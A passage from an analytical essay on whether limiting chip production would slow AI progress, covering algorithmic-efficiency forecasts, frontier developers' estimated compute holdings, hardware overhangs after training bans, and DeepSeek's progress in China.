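Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from the opposite assumption, that compute is the only input limiting research on algorithms. They measure AI by its time horizon, the length of task (in the time a human would take) that it completes half the time. Their equation for algorithmic efficiency *A* is

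d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) *E*^*λ*

*E* is the compute used for experiments, *λ* measures how much extra compute speeds up research, and *β* measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. In the long run, efficiency, *A*, grows at *λ*/*β* times the growth rate of *E*. Efficiency therefore depends on compute as much as training does, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

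OpenAI's own spending projections have the growth of compute slowing from about 2028. The researchers estimate that, with this slowdown, AI would first succeed at half of month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. An 80% success rate on these tasks would be delayed by seven years.

The equation also shows how a freeze on experimental compute would affect progress. Suppose that each year efficiency has tripled and experimental compute has grown 5-fold, and that quadrupling the compute doubles the speed of research (*λ* = ½). If the compute then stops growing, efficiency rises about 5-fold over the next three years, instead of 27-fold at the old rate.

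Whitfill and colleagues found that within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the methods stay the same, the time horizon rose with training compute roughly as they predicted. This is some evidence for the value of training compute, but it doesn't test their most important assumption, that algorithms need compute to improve. Epoch AI also observes that models have improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and attributes the improvement mainly to better data. The calendar dates deserve less weight than the size of the delay, because they assume that the seven-month doubling time continues, and Ho, Denain and colleagues found that capabilities had been improving almost twice as fast since April 2024.

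The assumption would fail more seriously if AI systems took over the research. AI researchers could be copied onto existing chips, and their discoveries might make the next generation of AI researchers better or cheaper to run. Epoch AI explains that this cycle speeds up if doubling the total research effort to date more than doubles efficiency, and published estimates disagree on whether it does. The writer thinks an explosive acceleration is unlikely, because many improvements yield their gains only in larger training runs, but still gives about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold gain in one year. A limit on chip production would do little to prevent this, because existing chips would be enough.

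### Room in the existing stock

Frontier developers can also expand without any new chips, by taking a larger share of the existing ones. Epoch AI estimates what the five largest were using in December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
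| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The central estimates add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the worldwide total if 16 million were running. The rest ran recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, image and video generators, and much else.

OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. If the number of chips running worldwide had stayed at 16 million, OpenAI could in principle have kept growing at that rate for another 19 months before it had every chip in the world.

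A single training run has even more room to grow. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the whole stock of 16 million ran for 100 days at 40% of that speed, it would perform about 5.5×10²⁸ operations, roughly 110 times as many as it took to train Grok 4. If the largest run grew 5-fold a year, it would take almost three years to reach that size. No developer could take over every chip or connect them all for one job, but even a tenth of the stock would allow a run 11 times as large as Grok 4's, which is about 18 months of growth. And if chip production were frozen at its current rate, the stock would still grow for several years.

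This kind of reallocation already happens. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. A company can also move chips from serving customers to research. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, so it could nearly double its research compute this way, but it would lose the revenue that pays for the chips.

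A limit on chip production would therefore affect the largest developers last. It would affect smaller companies, universities and anyone else who rents chips sooner, because the richest buyers would outbid them.

### What builds up behind a limit

A restriction on AI can create a hardware overhang, which is computing capacity that developers could quickly use once the restriction ends. If governments ban large training runs but let factories keep making chips, the capacity for a much larger run grows every year. Far less capacity accumulates if they freeze chip production instead.

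Suppose each restriction lasts three years and the stock of chips would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year. Suppose also that developers use a constant share of the stock for their largest training run unless the law stops them, and that efficiency triples every year with or without the restriction. The table shows effective compute as a multiple of its starting level.

| Restriction | Just before it ends | After the first full-sized run |
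|---|---|---|
| None | 420 | 420 |
| No training run larger than today's | 27 | 420 |
| No increase in annual chip production | 100 | 100 |

A ban on larger training runs is much stricter than a freeze on chip production while it lasts, but when the ban ends, developers can return to the old trend as soon as they finish a new run. After a production freeze, they have to wait for factories to make the chips that were not made during it. Customers would find other uses for the chips during a training ban, but developers could buy or rent them back.

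*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) makes a similar point with a model in which compute keeps growing while a developer waits. In the model, if a developer that never pauses needs half of its compute for its research, one that starts a year later can repeat that research with an eighth of its own. A pause in research therefore becomes easier to reverse with every year that chip production continues.

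A production limit can itself create an overhang if it leaves factories idle, because those factories could resume production faster than new ones could open. The compute reserve that Sastry and colleagues describe would create one deliberately, by storing chips for the government to release. Better algorithms could also accumulate. If the most valuable ideas need larger runs, some would go unused until the limit ended, and AI would then improve faster than it would from the growth in chips alone.

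### China as a test

The progress of the Chinese company DeepSeek suggests that compute matters less than supporters of a limit believe. China has only about a tenth of the computing capacity added since 2022, yet Epoch AI says DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, within months and with less training compute.

In the data behind MIRI's estimate, Grok 4 passed 65 points on the capability index in July 2025, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, whose weights anyone can download, did so less than three months later. Epoch AI estimates that training the DeepSeek model took 3.8×10²⁴ FLOP, under 1% of the compute used to train Grok 4.

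Taken literally, that comparison implies that efficiency improved by a factor of around two billion a year, so something other than better algorithms must explain most of it. The MIRI data generally leave out the compute used after a model's initial training, and Grok 4 used a lot of it. xAI may have used far more compute than it needed. A model can also score well because its developer prepared it for the tests.

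A country's share of chips is also a poor guide to whether one of its companies can train a good model. At 40% of peak speed, about 1,100 H100s could perform 3.8×10²⁴ operations in 100 days. Smugglers alone are thought to have brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China. The chip shortage is more likely to hurt Chinese developers when they run many experiments at once, serve large numbers of users, or attempt a training run on the scale of Grok 4's.

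Chinese developers also benefit from American progress. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the output of a stronger one, which can save a lot of compute. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capability with 3% of its training compute. Epoch AI thinks distillation may explain part of DeepSeek's quick progress, though it cites Nathan Lambert's argument that Chinese developers have not caught up by distillation alone.

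Distillation helps developers catch up to the frontier much more than it helps them advance it. Under a world production limit, the leading American developers would eventually run short of chips too, and Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from. China's record shows that controls on one country may not keep it far behind, but it overstates how well developers would do if the whole world had fewer chips.

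China has more compute than it appears to, by an unknown amount, because Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. The US rule of November 2026 on remote access could help show how much those rented chips mattered. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, the loss of rented chips would be one explanation. But Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China in the same week, so the effects of the two changes would be hard to separate.
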